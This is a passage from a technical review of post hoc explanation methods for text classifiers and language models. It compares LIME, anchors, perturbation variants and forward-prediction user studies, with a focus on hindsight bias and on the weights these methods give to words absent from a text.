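The result for ContextCite rests on only 35 answers from memory, and the classification is imperfect because a model might use a document but not repeat an absurd date from it. For the same model, the share of answers classed as coming from memory rose from 4.6% when the false dates were off by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they were off by 120 to 200 years.

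Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a related problem in ContextCite and three other methods. They compared how each method ranked the documents' parts before and after the model was trained on further material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider this a failure because a sentence that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact.

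That is true if an explanation should identify supporting evidence. But if the model no longer needs the sentence, a low score correctly shows that deleting it has little effect. The same difficulty arises with "dreadful awful", except that here one of the two copies is in the model's memory. A user who sees a low score can't tell whether the sentence is irrelevant or redundant.

### Citations added afterwards

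Language models can also cite sources for their answers, and these citations are a closer parallel to hindsight. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for citing a document that matches what the model had already learned but that the model didn't actually use. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

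In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this by copying four words from a model's answer into a document it had not cited. In one case, a model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

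Such changes affected 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document. It does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful, and the altered document did contain part of the claim.

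### When the answer is wrong

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation that attributions require. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), for example, studies how many model runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) train a method to predict these scores from the model's attention, so it needs no extra runs after training. They work with language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text, and the method adds only 2% to 7% to the time these models take to answer. Leave-one-out deletion took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 perturbations took 68 to 88 times as long.

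In tests on Gemma models, Jevidence identified the evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions more accurately than LIME, SHAP, ContextCite or leave-one-out deletion. It often found the right evidence even when the model's answer was wrong, while the perturbation methods were less reliable in those cases.

Cheng and colleagues wanted evidence that helps to answer the question, whereas leave-one-out deletion measures what affected the answer given, so this result does not show that the perturbation methods explained the model badly. If the office assistant had received the message about Room 9 but still answered "Room 4", deletion would correctly rank "The board meets in Room 4" first. But a user who checked only that sentence would think the wrong answer was correct.

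## Whether readers could have predicted the output

An explanation can look convincing and still not help readers predict the model's next answer. Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, gave an example in a 2018 talk, *Questioning Question Answering Answers*. A model reads a passage that describes the Rhine as the second-longest river in Central and Western Europe, after the Danube. The model correctly answers "the Danube" when asked for the longest river, but wrongly gives the same answer when asked for the second longest. Singh then asks about the second-longest river in "Germany's part of Europe". He remarks that people who have seen LIME's explanations of the first two answers have little idea what the model will answer unless they run it.

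Suppose LIME gave "longest" the largest weight for the first question. A reader who has already seen the model's answer, "the Danube", will probably find this convincing, because the Danube is the longest river. But the reader can't tell from the weight how the model would answer if the question also contained "second", a word that LIME never tried.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and others in which people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real content as when given genuine ones.

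### How a forward-prediction test works

Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is a poor test. Forward prediction requires them to state the model's output before they see it. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed showing participants an input with its explanation and asking what the model would output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that this is too easy with LIME, which normally displays the predicted probability. They therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another.

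In the forward test, participants first studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time. The first round of predictions is the control, so the test credits an explanation method only for improvement over that round.

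The model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants could not do well by always giving the true label. They had to answer every time, even when unsure.

Hase and Bansal added a counterfactual test, which is closer to how people use LIME. Participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

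Both tests are limited by using each participant as their own control. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so any improvement could come partly from practice or from a second look at the examples.

### LIME's small effect on text

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates. In the text task, the students predicted how a classifier would judge excerpts from film reviews. In the other task, they used tables of personal data to predict whether a model would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, they predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly on text and 70.7% on tables. The results below combine the forward and counterfactual tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

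| Explanation | Change on text (points) | Change on tables (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchors (rules, described below) | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Most similar known example | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Edits that reverse the output | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All four together | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

The only clear success was LIME on tables. Its result on text is compatible with anything from a loss of eight points to a gain of ten, so LIME may still help with text, but any benefit was too small to detect with 190 responses.

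Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.78. But higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. On text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People could evidently feel that an explanation accounted for an output without being able to use it to predict correctly. Hindsight bias would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary overconfidence, and Hase and Bansal did not ask participants how predictable the outputs had been.

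One of their failures is much like the complaint classifier's explanation of "please send the invoice". The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, all with weights smaller than 0.04, and an intercept of 0.91. The model classified the altered review, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Three of LIME's five words had changed, but readers could not have told from such small weights that this would change the prediction. With explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

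### González and Søgaard's experiment

People can sometimes predict a model's output without understanding the model. Someone who knows that a classifier labels sentiment can read a review, decide that it is positive and guess that the classifier will label it positive. González and Søgaard tried to remove this advantage by hiding the task from participants in three of their five tests.

The two known tasks were judging sentiment and detecting hate speech in tweets. The hidden tasks were sorting sentences into six ranges of length and deciding whether the main verb was in the past or present tense and whether the subject was singular or plural. For the hidden tasks, participants saw only texts and outputs and had to work out the connection. All the classifiers represented the text with the language model BERT. González and Søgaard left the classifiers untuned so that their outputs on the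 known tasks would often differ from the participants' own judgments.

The 30 participants had at least an undergraduate education and some knowledge of computer science and machine learning. In each training session, they guessed the model's output for 25 texts and saw the answer after each guess. They then predicted the outputs for 15 new texts without feedback. Some sessions had no explanations, some had LIME's and some had random ones. Three groups of participants rotated through these conditions with different batches of texts, which evened out differences between people and between batches.

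In the LIME sessions, participants saw the three highest-ranked words highlighted in both training and testing. González and Søgaard removed the class names and probabilities and turned the highlights grey, because LIME's usual colours would have shown which class each word supported.

The researchers included the training phase because an earlier study of LIME had none, which left participants to assume that the model was nearly always right. A trial with one person suggested that training helps. On texts the model had misjudged, the person's accuracy rose from 40% to 55% for sentiment and from 37% to 53% for hate speech. But with 20 texts per condition, each rise is only about three answers.

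The main results give the share of outputs that participants predicted correctly and the average length of a test session in minutes and seconds.

| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Time, no explanation | Time, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (known) | 55.7% | 69.4% | 3:00 | 1:50 |
| Hate speech (known) | 56.2% | 71.5% | 2:18 | 1:10 |
| Sentence length (hidden) | 47.0% | 31.0% | 5:32 | 8:15 |
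| Subject number (hidden) | 50.0% | 43.0% | 9:43 | 8:50 |
| Tense (hidden) | 54.2% | 58.1% | 7:02 | 4:51 |

LIME made people significantly more accurate and faster on both known tasks. On hate speech, it also reduced their agreement with the true labels, from 70.6% to 60.9%. Participants were apparently relying less on their own judgment and more on the model's, as the task required.

Sentence length, which word weights cannot express, was the only task on which LIME made readers significantly less accurate at predicting the model's output. The three highlighted words direct attention to what the sentence is about. González and Søgaard call this an anchoring effect, meaning that people relied too heavily on the first information they noticed. The differences in accuracy on subject number and tense could easily be chance.

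González and Søgaard conclude that LIME may help only when people can combine it with roughly correct beliefs about the task. That is plausible, but the known and hidden tasks also differed in other ways. A cleaner comparison would give two groups the same sentiment classifier and tell only one group that it classifies sentiment.

The hidden tasks may also have been nearly impossible. Participants scored near the 50% expected by chance on tense and subject number, with or without LIME. González and Søgaard write that they balanced right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did. If they did so for tense, half of the outputs in training were wrong, and no one could have inferred the rule from them. The results suggest that errors were at least more common than usual. Without explanations, participants matched the model on 54.2% of the tense items and the true answer on 44.9%. That gap is possible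 only if the model was wrong on at least 9% of those items, compared with its normal 6%.

The improved scores with LIME on the known tasks partly measure how well people can recover an output from its explanation, because LIME computed the test highlights from the output that participants were trying to predict. A grey highlight on "dreadful", for example, doesn't name the class, but it makes "negative" an easy guess. The random highlights could have shown how much any highlighting helps, but González and Søgaard report no results for them.

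Even after training, people could predict only 56% of the sentiment classifier's outputs from the text alone, without explanations, on a selection with many errors. The definition of hindsight bias requires this baseline, but the experiment had no second group that saw the outputs and then judged how predictable they were.

### Forward prediction in question answering

Participants in Sydorova and colleagues' study saw each answer before judging its explanation. A later experiment in González's thesis, carried out with Anna Rogers and Søgaard, avoided this. Participants read a question and a passage and marked the words they expected the model to give as its answer. They saw the model's actual answer only after the software had locked their choice.

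The experiment compared two gradient-based explanation methods, not LIME, and collected about 4,300 predictions from 123 people. One of the models answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Another had learned to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. It was right only about 15% of the time, so knowing the correct answer did little to help people predict the model's output. Both methods helped in the standard setting, but their ranking changed when the model behaved unlike a person. Researchers who test only accurate models can therefore mistake readers' own knowledge for a benefit of the explanation.

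According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), interpretability researchers rarely try to infer a model's rules by predicting its outputs on new inputs. The paper does so for 270 models that classify strings of brackets, and finds that their attention patterns can reveal how they will treat unfamiliar strings. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) proposes treating a system as interpretable when a person's inferences match the machine's, but concludes that checking this directly is intractable because there are too many combinations to test.

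### Anchors

LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, recognised the problem early. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they judged explanations by how often people think they can predict the model's output (coverage), how often those predictions are right (precision) and how much effort predicting takes. In *Anchors* (2018), they replaced LIME's weights with a rule about when the output will stay the same.

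"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives the example of the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labels positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly expect the word to count as positive in other sentences. The anchor is a rule that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always label it positive. If either word is missing, the reader knows the rule doesn't apply.

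Formally, a rule A is an anchor for the instance x if x satisfies it and

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ,

where z is a perturbation, f gives the predicted class and τ is the required precision, set at 0.95. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step it runs the model on more perturbations until it can tell which candidates are the most precise. Among the rules that reach the threshold, it chooses the one that applies to the largest share of perturbations.

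Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. In the part of the study closest to text, a model answered questions about two images, and the explanations covered the words of the question. Participants saw some of the model's answers and then predicted its answers to 20 new questions about the same image, choosing "I don't know" unless they were very confident. They made these predictions before and after seeing an explanation.

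| Explanation | Image 1: predictions made | Image 1: correct | Image 2: predictions made | Image 2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 30.8% | 68.4% |
| LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 76.3% |
| Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

On the first image, LIME nearly doubled the share of questions on which people felt very confident but did not make their predictions more accurate. Out of every 100 questions, they got about 41 right and 30 wrong with LIME, compared with about 30 right and only 2 wrong with anchors. The increase in confidence with LIME is the closest these experiments come to showing that an explanation makes a model seem more predictable than it is. However, people were predicting future outputs, and hindsight bias concerns an output the reader already knows.

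LIME did better than anchors in some tests. In a test with criminal records, people who had seen one explanation were about 98% accurate with either method, but those with LIME felt able to predict 55% of cases, against 25% for those with anchors. In a test on income, after two explanations, people with LIME felt able to predict 78.5% of cases, against 62.3% for those with anchors, and were slightly more accurate (89.9% against 87.4%).

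The option to say "I don't know" also explains much of the difference from Hase and Bansal's result, in which anchors improved predictions on text by only 1.71 points. Hase and Bansal made participants answer every time, and a narrow rule doesn't help with an input it doesn't cover. For example, the anchor for the "bittersweet" review was that single word, which the altered version didn't contain. Which test is fairer depends on whether users could decline to guess in practice.

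Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an output near the decision boundary may need a very specific rule, or anchor. For one person, whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions and so applied to hardly anyone else. They also acknowledge that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input, and that the guarantee holds only for the perturbations, which may be unlike real inputs.

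Because of this last limit, an anchor can fail to show that a prediction depended on a word being absent, just as LIME does. If the program only deleted words from "please send the invoice", every perturbation would count as a complaint, and even an empty rule would have a precision of 1. The program for anchors replaces words instead, so "thanks" could appear. But if "thanks" appeared in only 3% of perturbations, the empty rule would still have a precision of 0.97 and would pass the test. A reader would then expect every similar message to count as a complaint, including those with "thanks".

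Anchors can also hide how close a decision was. In the barely positive restaurant review, "excellent" outweighs "slow" and "overpriced" together. The review stays positive whichever words other than "excellent" a program deletes, so that word alone would be a perfect anchor for deletions. The rule is true, but it doesn't show that the probability was only 0.55.

### Thinking before seeing the explanation

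Another remedy is to change the order in which people receive information. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the radiologist think about a possible explanation before seeing the map. They also imagine a diagnostic system that would have each member of a care team review the case alone first, and would show similar patients who received a different diagnosis. They do not test this idea either.

Delaying only the explanation might not reduce hindsight bias, because the radiologist would still know the model's prediction. It could even make the bias worse, since an outcome seems more inevitable once people can explain it. Following Roese and Vohs, the software could instead ask the radiologist why the output might have been different. *HIVE* takes a similar approach to reducing confirmation bias with its "distinction task", where participants have to consider several explanations at once.

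Hiding the output as well would address the problem better. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", which can mean making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation and its explanation. A radiologist's diagnosis is different from a prediction of the model's output, so the software would need to collect both. Written answers would also make it harder for the radiologist to claim later that the output had been obvious.

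### The defence of post hoc explanation

Hatherley and colleagues argue that critics hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard than the explanations people give. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment. Doctors and patients still rely on experts' explanations, even though these can be biased and encourage overconfidence.

In a 2024 study by Senoner and others, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI's output came with a map of the regions that mattered. The participants were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A 2021 study by Wang and Yin found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input. These results, along with LIME's success on tabular data in Hase and Bansal's experiment, count against any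 general claim that explanations after the fact only create an illusion of understanding.

The comparison with human experts is fair, but a common fault can still do harm. A doctor influenced by hindsight may wrongly testify that a colleague should have spotted a tumour. Courts have reason to guard against this error whether it comes from a person or from software.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations, though approximate, can produce knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses the explanations suggest. Its main example is a study by Klein and others, who trained a model to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue. The explanations highlighted fat cells near clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the two were significantly closer together in patients with diabetes,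 after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

Here the explanation led to an investigation, and the measurements could have contradicted it. But the measurements tested a claim about diabetes, not whether someone who had studied the explanations could predict the model's output for a new tissue sample. Oh notes that researchers can examine a model's internal states more systematically than a human expert's thinking. Researchers can also run the model on as many new samples as they like, which makes forward prediction much easier to test on a model than on a doctor.

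## Remedies that change the neighbourhood

Deleting words from "please send the invoice" cannot produce a message containing "thanks". Several methods build perturbations in other ways, and some of them introduce new words. Researchers developed these methods mainly to avoid unnatural inputs such as "please the", not to reduce hindsight bias. They therefore seldom measured whether a word missing from the text can receive a weight, which is what matters most for hindsight bias.

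### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME leaves. Each perturbation still starts from a mask. The words marked 1 stay unchanged, and the language model writes new text in place of the words marked 0, once for each mask. The scoring and fitting then work as in LIME.

For half of the perturbations, the language model must choose words that keep the predicted label. For the other half, it must choose words that push the text towards a different label, without using synonyms for the important words it replaces. With "dreadful service", the first instruction might produce "dreadful food" and the second "wonderful service". Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 perturbations per text and get all of them from one request to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

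Tests of the method used BERT classifiers for judging sentiment (SST-2), detecting hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and spotting ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Each test used 50 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. People had highlighted words in the texts as reasons for the label, and the score below measures how well an explanation ranks those words above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

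| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report these as gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. The largest percentages arise because LIME scored far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking on CoLA would raise its score to 0.745, higher than any method in the table. LIME may have explained the wrong class. Mihaila and colleagues used the standard software's default settings, which explain class 1. In CoLA, class 1 is "acceptable", but the test contained only unacceptable sentences. Explaining the wrong one of two classes reverses the sign of every weight. On SST-2, where the test had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the mistake would roughly cancel out, which fits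 LIME's score of 0.510 there. This is only an inference from the numbers, but it makes SHAP a safer baseline. LIME-LLM's lead over SHAP is 0.15 on SST-2, 0.11 on HateXplain and 0.05 on CoLA.

Even that lead is in agreement with people, not in faithfulness to the classifier. An explanation can score well because it resembles the reasons a person would give for a known label, whether or not the classifier used them.

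LIME-LLM still gives weights only to the original words. The surrogate's only input is the mask, which records that a word is gone but not what replaced it, so a new word can change the weights without receiving one. This can produce a worse error than LIME's four zeros, which left out the real reason but did not give a false one. Suppose the language model, told to make "please send the invoice" look less like a complaint, replaces "please" with "thanks", and the probability of "complaint" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If no other replacement changes the output, the surrogate gives "please" a weight of 0.8, although the classifier ignores that word.

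LIME-LLM also uses the known output at a new point, by including the predicted label in its instructions to the language model. The classifier still scores every text, so the instructions cannot determine the result on their own, but the neighbourhood depends on what the language model predicts will matter for that label.

### LLiMe

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limits of LIME's vocabulary more explicitly. Angiulli and colleagues object that subsets of the original text may not represent all the classes, and that LIME's explanations do little more than confirm that a word matters or show what happens without it. In their method, a language model guided by the classifier's outputs writes whole neighbouring sentences, so that the neighbourhood covers every class. These sentences can contain words that the original lacks.

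A bag-of-words surrogate fitted to such sentences can give a new word its own weight if its feature list includes that word. LLiMe also returns edits that would influence the classifier's decision. For the invoice message, a suitable edit would be to add "thanks", which LIME's explanation leaves out.

A free paraphrase has the drawback of changing several things at once, according to Mihaila and colleagues. If "please send the invoice" becomes "thanks for forwarding the bill", a linear surrogate cannot isolate from that sentence alone which new word changed the output. In their tests, LLiMe scored 0.439 on SST-2, 0.480 on HateXplain and 0.391 on CoLA, all below chance. It also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. However, these scores are a poor test of LLiMe's main advantage, because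 people can highlight only words that are in the text, so a correct weight for an absent word gets no credit.

### Neighbours built from other texts

*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods with the clearest success on absent words, XPROA and XPROB. Both start from real texts that resemble the instance but that the classifier puts in the opposite class.

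XPROA uses an autoencoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a text. The program works as follows:

1. It finds the 20 nearest texts in the opposite class.
2. It picks pairs of them and generates texts at points between the two.
3. It takes the generated texts that are still in the opposite class and moves from each towards the instance in small steps, producing more texts on the way.
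4. It repeats the process from the closest opposite-class texts found so far.
5. It keeps equal numbers of the closest texts from each class.

XPROB avoids the neural network because Cai and colleagues are uneasy about explaining one opaque model with another. It takes 80 similar texts from the opposite class and inserts words from the instance one at a time, wherever the neighbouring words make them most likely, so that the texts gradually resemble the instance more closely.

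In both methods, the surrogate has a weight for every word in the neighbourhood, including words that were not in the instance. Cai and colleagues call these words "extrinsic" and list the most important ones separately. For the invoice message, every similar text that is not a complaint contains "thanks". Half of the neighbourhood would contain the word and score 0.1, and the other half would lack it and score 0.9, so the surrogate would give "thanks" its correct weight of −0.8.

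One of XPROA's real examples reveals a fault that LIME could not have found. A neural network trained on Yelp restaurant reviews labelled "the desserts were very bland" as negative with 0.99 confidence. XPROA's extrinsic words were "good", "sausage" and "rooms". The network did react to "sausage" and "rooms", although they looked like noise. It classified "the sausage were very good" as negative, and it gave "the rooms were very good" only 0.56 for "positive", compared with 0.91 for the same sentence about desserts. Both words were rare in the training data and occurred mostly in negative reviews.

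To compare the methods, Cai and colleagues edited each text according to its explanation and measured how far the classifier's confidence in the original class fell. They deleted words that supported that class, repeated words that counted against it, and added any extrinsic words that also counted against it.

| Data and classifier | LIME | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
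| Amazon, neural network | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that LIME is at a disadvantage because it adds no new words. This matters for hindsight bias because the explanations with extrinsic words told users much more about what would have changed the result. But new words alone were not enough, since two earlier methods that also introduce them lowered confidence by only 0.11 to 0.46.

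The texts in these tests averaged fewer than nine words, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a long email. XPROA took about 15 seconds per explanation for the random forests, compared with about 0.1 for LIME and 1 for XPROB. The extrinsic words can also be hard to interpret. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024), one list for a positive Amazon review consists of "please" and "not". To find out whether "please" matters, a user would need to add it to the review and run the classifier again.

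### Swapping words for similar ones

A simpler way to bring in new words is to replace some existing words with similar ones. Miron, Frasincar and Truşcǎ, in *Explaining a Deep Learning Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification*, do this for a model that classifies the sentiment a restaurant review expresses about one aspect, such as the owner or the food. Their program gives each word outside the aspect a set probability, at first 50%, of being replaced by a word with the same part of speech and a similar vector in the model's representation of words. For example, "the owner is belligerent to guests that have a complaint" became "this owner is belligerent to people that make a request".

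Replacing words with similar ones tends to leave the label unchanged, so the neighbourhood may contain few examples of the other classes. Miron and colleagues therefore generate 5,000 perturbations and keep 150, aiming for 50 each labelled negative, neutral and positive.

This reportedly improved both the balance and the surrogate's fit. Over 25 test sentences, the share of neutral perturbations rose from 0.3% to 5.9%, and the share of perturbations on which the surrogate matched the model rose from 90.1% to 91.1%. With a replacement probability of 70%, the match rose to 92.7%. At 100%, some sentences stopped making sense, and the surrogate mislabelled 12% of the original sentences.

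The labels were still poorly balanced. The filtered perturbations were 32.5% negative, 5.9% neutral and 61.6% positive, almost the same mix as the 25 original sentences (32%, 8% and 60%). If the program had found 50 perturbations of each kind for every sentence, each share would have been a third, so many neighbourhoods must have contained mostly the label the model had already predicted.

This method can give weight to absent words, because its surrogate covers the whole vocabulary of the dataset and so calculates weights for replacement words. But the explanation shows only the most influential words from the original sentence. Displaying the replacement words as well would need no extra calculation and would make the method useful against hindsight bias. It would still miss many absent words, because the program swaps words but never inserts any, and "thanks" may not be similar enough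 to any word in the message to replace it.

### Replacing words with BERT's guesses

More natural perturbations do not always lead to better explanations. In 2020, Siwon Kim and others proposed input marginalization, a version of leave-one-out deletion that replaces each word instead of removing it. BERT suggests words for the gap, each with a probability, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over the suggestions. The score for word i is

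aᵢ = L( f(x) ) − L( Σ p(w | the other words) · f(x with w in position i) ),

summed over the suggested words w, where L(p) = log₂(p / (1 − p)) turns a probability into log-odds.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a basic flaw in this score. If BERT can predict the original word from its context, the average consists almost entirely of the original output, and the score is close to zero. In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.9 with "hot" and 0.1 with any other word. The average is then 0.8998, and "hot" appears not to matter, though deleting it might lower the output by 0.8. Pham and colleagues randomised part of the classifier three times, and the scores for such words stayed near zero. The problem is common, because BERT predicted the missing word correctly between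 49% and 65% of the time on their three datasets.

A predictable word such as "hot" adds little information to the rest of the sentence, but the classifier may still depend on it. Because an attribution is supposed to describe the classifier, the word's predictability does not by itself justify a low score.

Kim and others reported that input marginalization beat simpler methods. Pham and colleagues traced this result to the metric, which replaced the highest-ranked words with BERT's guesses and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They repeated the comparison with a metric that deletes those words instead. The table gives the classifier's average confidence as up to 20% of the words are deleted, so lower is better.

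| Dataset | What the metric does | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | Replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the metric alters words the same way the method does. Leave-one-out deletion ranks "hot" highly because deleting it changes the output a lot, and a metric that deletes "hot" will measure the same change. A metric that uses BERT to choose a replacement will usually put "hot" back, so the output stays the same and the high ranking looks like a mistake. The same concern applies to Cai and colleagues' comparison, which added extrinsic words with XPROB's own editing procedure.

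Pham and colleagues then used tests that avoid this problem. In one, they took every SST-2 text, removed the 10% of words that each method ranked highest, and retrained the classifier. A better explanation should leave the new classifier less accurate. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out deletion and to 76.2% with input marginalization. Leave-one-out deletion also agreed better with human highlights overall on all three datasets. They found no evidence that input marginalization was the better method.

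Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, whereas deleting about half of the words, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. LIME therefore has more to gain from natural replacements than methods that delete one word. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words LIME deletes with BERT's most likely predictions, LIME's explanations became slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests. Their agreement with human highlights fell slightly, from an F1 score of 0.568 to 0.557.

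This last result conflicts with LIME-LLM's large gain on the same kind of film-review data. In Pham and colleagues' tests, ordinary LIME agreed with human highlights better than leave-one-out deletion did, so LIME's chance-level score in the LIME-LLM comparison is even more surprising.

Input marginalization and LIME with BERT's guesses score only the original words, so neither can give weight to an absent word. Any effect of a replacement counts towards the word it replaced, as with "please" and "thanks". The anchors program also replaces words, but its rules contain only words from the instance.

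### Changing how LIME samples

*GLIME* attributes much of LIME's instability to the closeness weights. On images, LIME removes regions instead of words and gives a perturbation with r regions missing a weight of exp(−r/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. At the default σ of 0.25, removing one region reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷. In an image with 20 regions, a typical perturbation lacks ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The data then have almost no influence on the fit compared with the ridge penalty.

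The proposed solution is to sample nearby perturbations more often instead of weighting distant ones less. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each region with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all perturbations equally. It converges to the same weights as LIME but needs far fewer perturbations. In tests on photographs, its top 20 regions were almost identical between runs.

Some of that stability may be meaningless. By the formula, GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 removes a given region only about once in nine million draws, so a thousand perturbations of an image with 50 regions would nearly always be a thousand copies of the original. No method could learn from these copies which region matters, and repeated runs would agree because they all lacked this information. The results at larger bandwidths are more meaningful.

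The diagnosis is also less relevant to text, where LIME's closeness weights fall much more slowly. GLIME-Binomial was still more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews. It uses the same masks as LIME and converges to the same weights, so it assigns no weight to words absent from the review. Other versions add random noise to the pixels, which has no direct equivalent for words. The general framework allows any sampling distribution, including one that adds words, but *GLIME* does not test one on text.

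### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues change the model rather than the perturbations. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This training made BERT more accurate on incomplete texts.

In arguing for this, they call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. One example they give is an explanation that people take for the basis of a decision but that was selected afterwards. This is close to hindsight bias, but their own concern is that models give partly accidental outputs for unfamiliar fragments.

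Their results nevertheless include a rare measurement of overstatement, using a metric called sufficiency. Sufficiency is the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full text minus its confidence on only the words that the explanation selected. If the full text gives 0.70 and the selected words give 0.85, sufficiency is −0.15. A negative value means that the selected words make the predicted class look more certain than the full text does, which is an error under the definition of hindsight bias. Lower sufficiency is conventionally considered better, so explanations with this error get better scores.

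For models trained on fragments, LIME's average sufficiency was −14.9 percentage points on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, and −5.9 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. It was close to zero on two other datasets and +27.1 on SNLI, a task about how two sentences relate. Hase and colleagues also designed a method that searches for the best-scoring words, and its average was negative on four of the five datasets, with a low of −20.3. These results are good evidence that explanations can overstate a prediction, especially when a program chooses the words for that purpose, though LIME does not always do so. The effect remained after training on fragments, so unfamiliar inputs cannot be the whole cause.

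Like the original LIME, this remedy only deletes words, so an absent word still gets no weight. It may even make the model rely less on absent words. A copy of "thanks please send the invoice" without "thanks" keeps the label "not a complaint", which teaches the classifier that a short message without that word can belong to either class. The retrained classifier might be better, but the explanation no longer describes the model that was in use before.

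### Pooling explanations of many texts

LIME's explanation of a message can include "thanks" only if the message contains that word. Pooling gets around this by collecting the weights from many instances. Suppose a company uses LIME to explain the complaint classifier's predictions for 100 messages, 30 of which contain "thanks". LIME gives the word a weight of −0.8 in each of those 30 and no weight in the other 70. Anyone who sees the pooled list can then notice that "please send the invoice" lacks "thanks", the classifier's most influential word.

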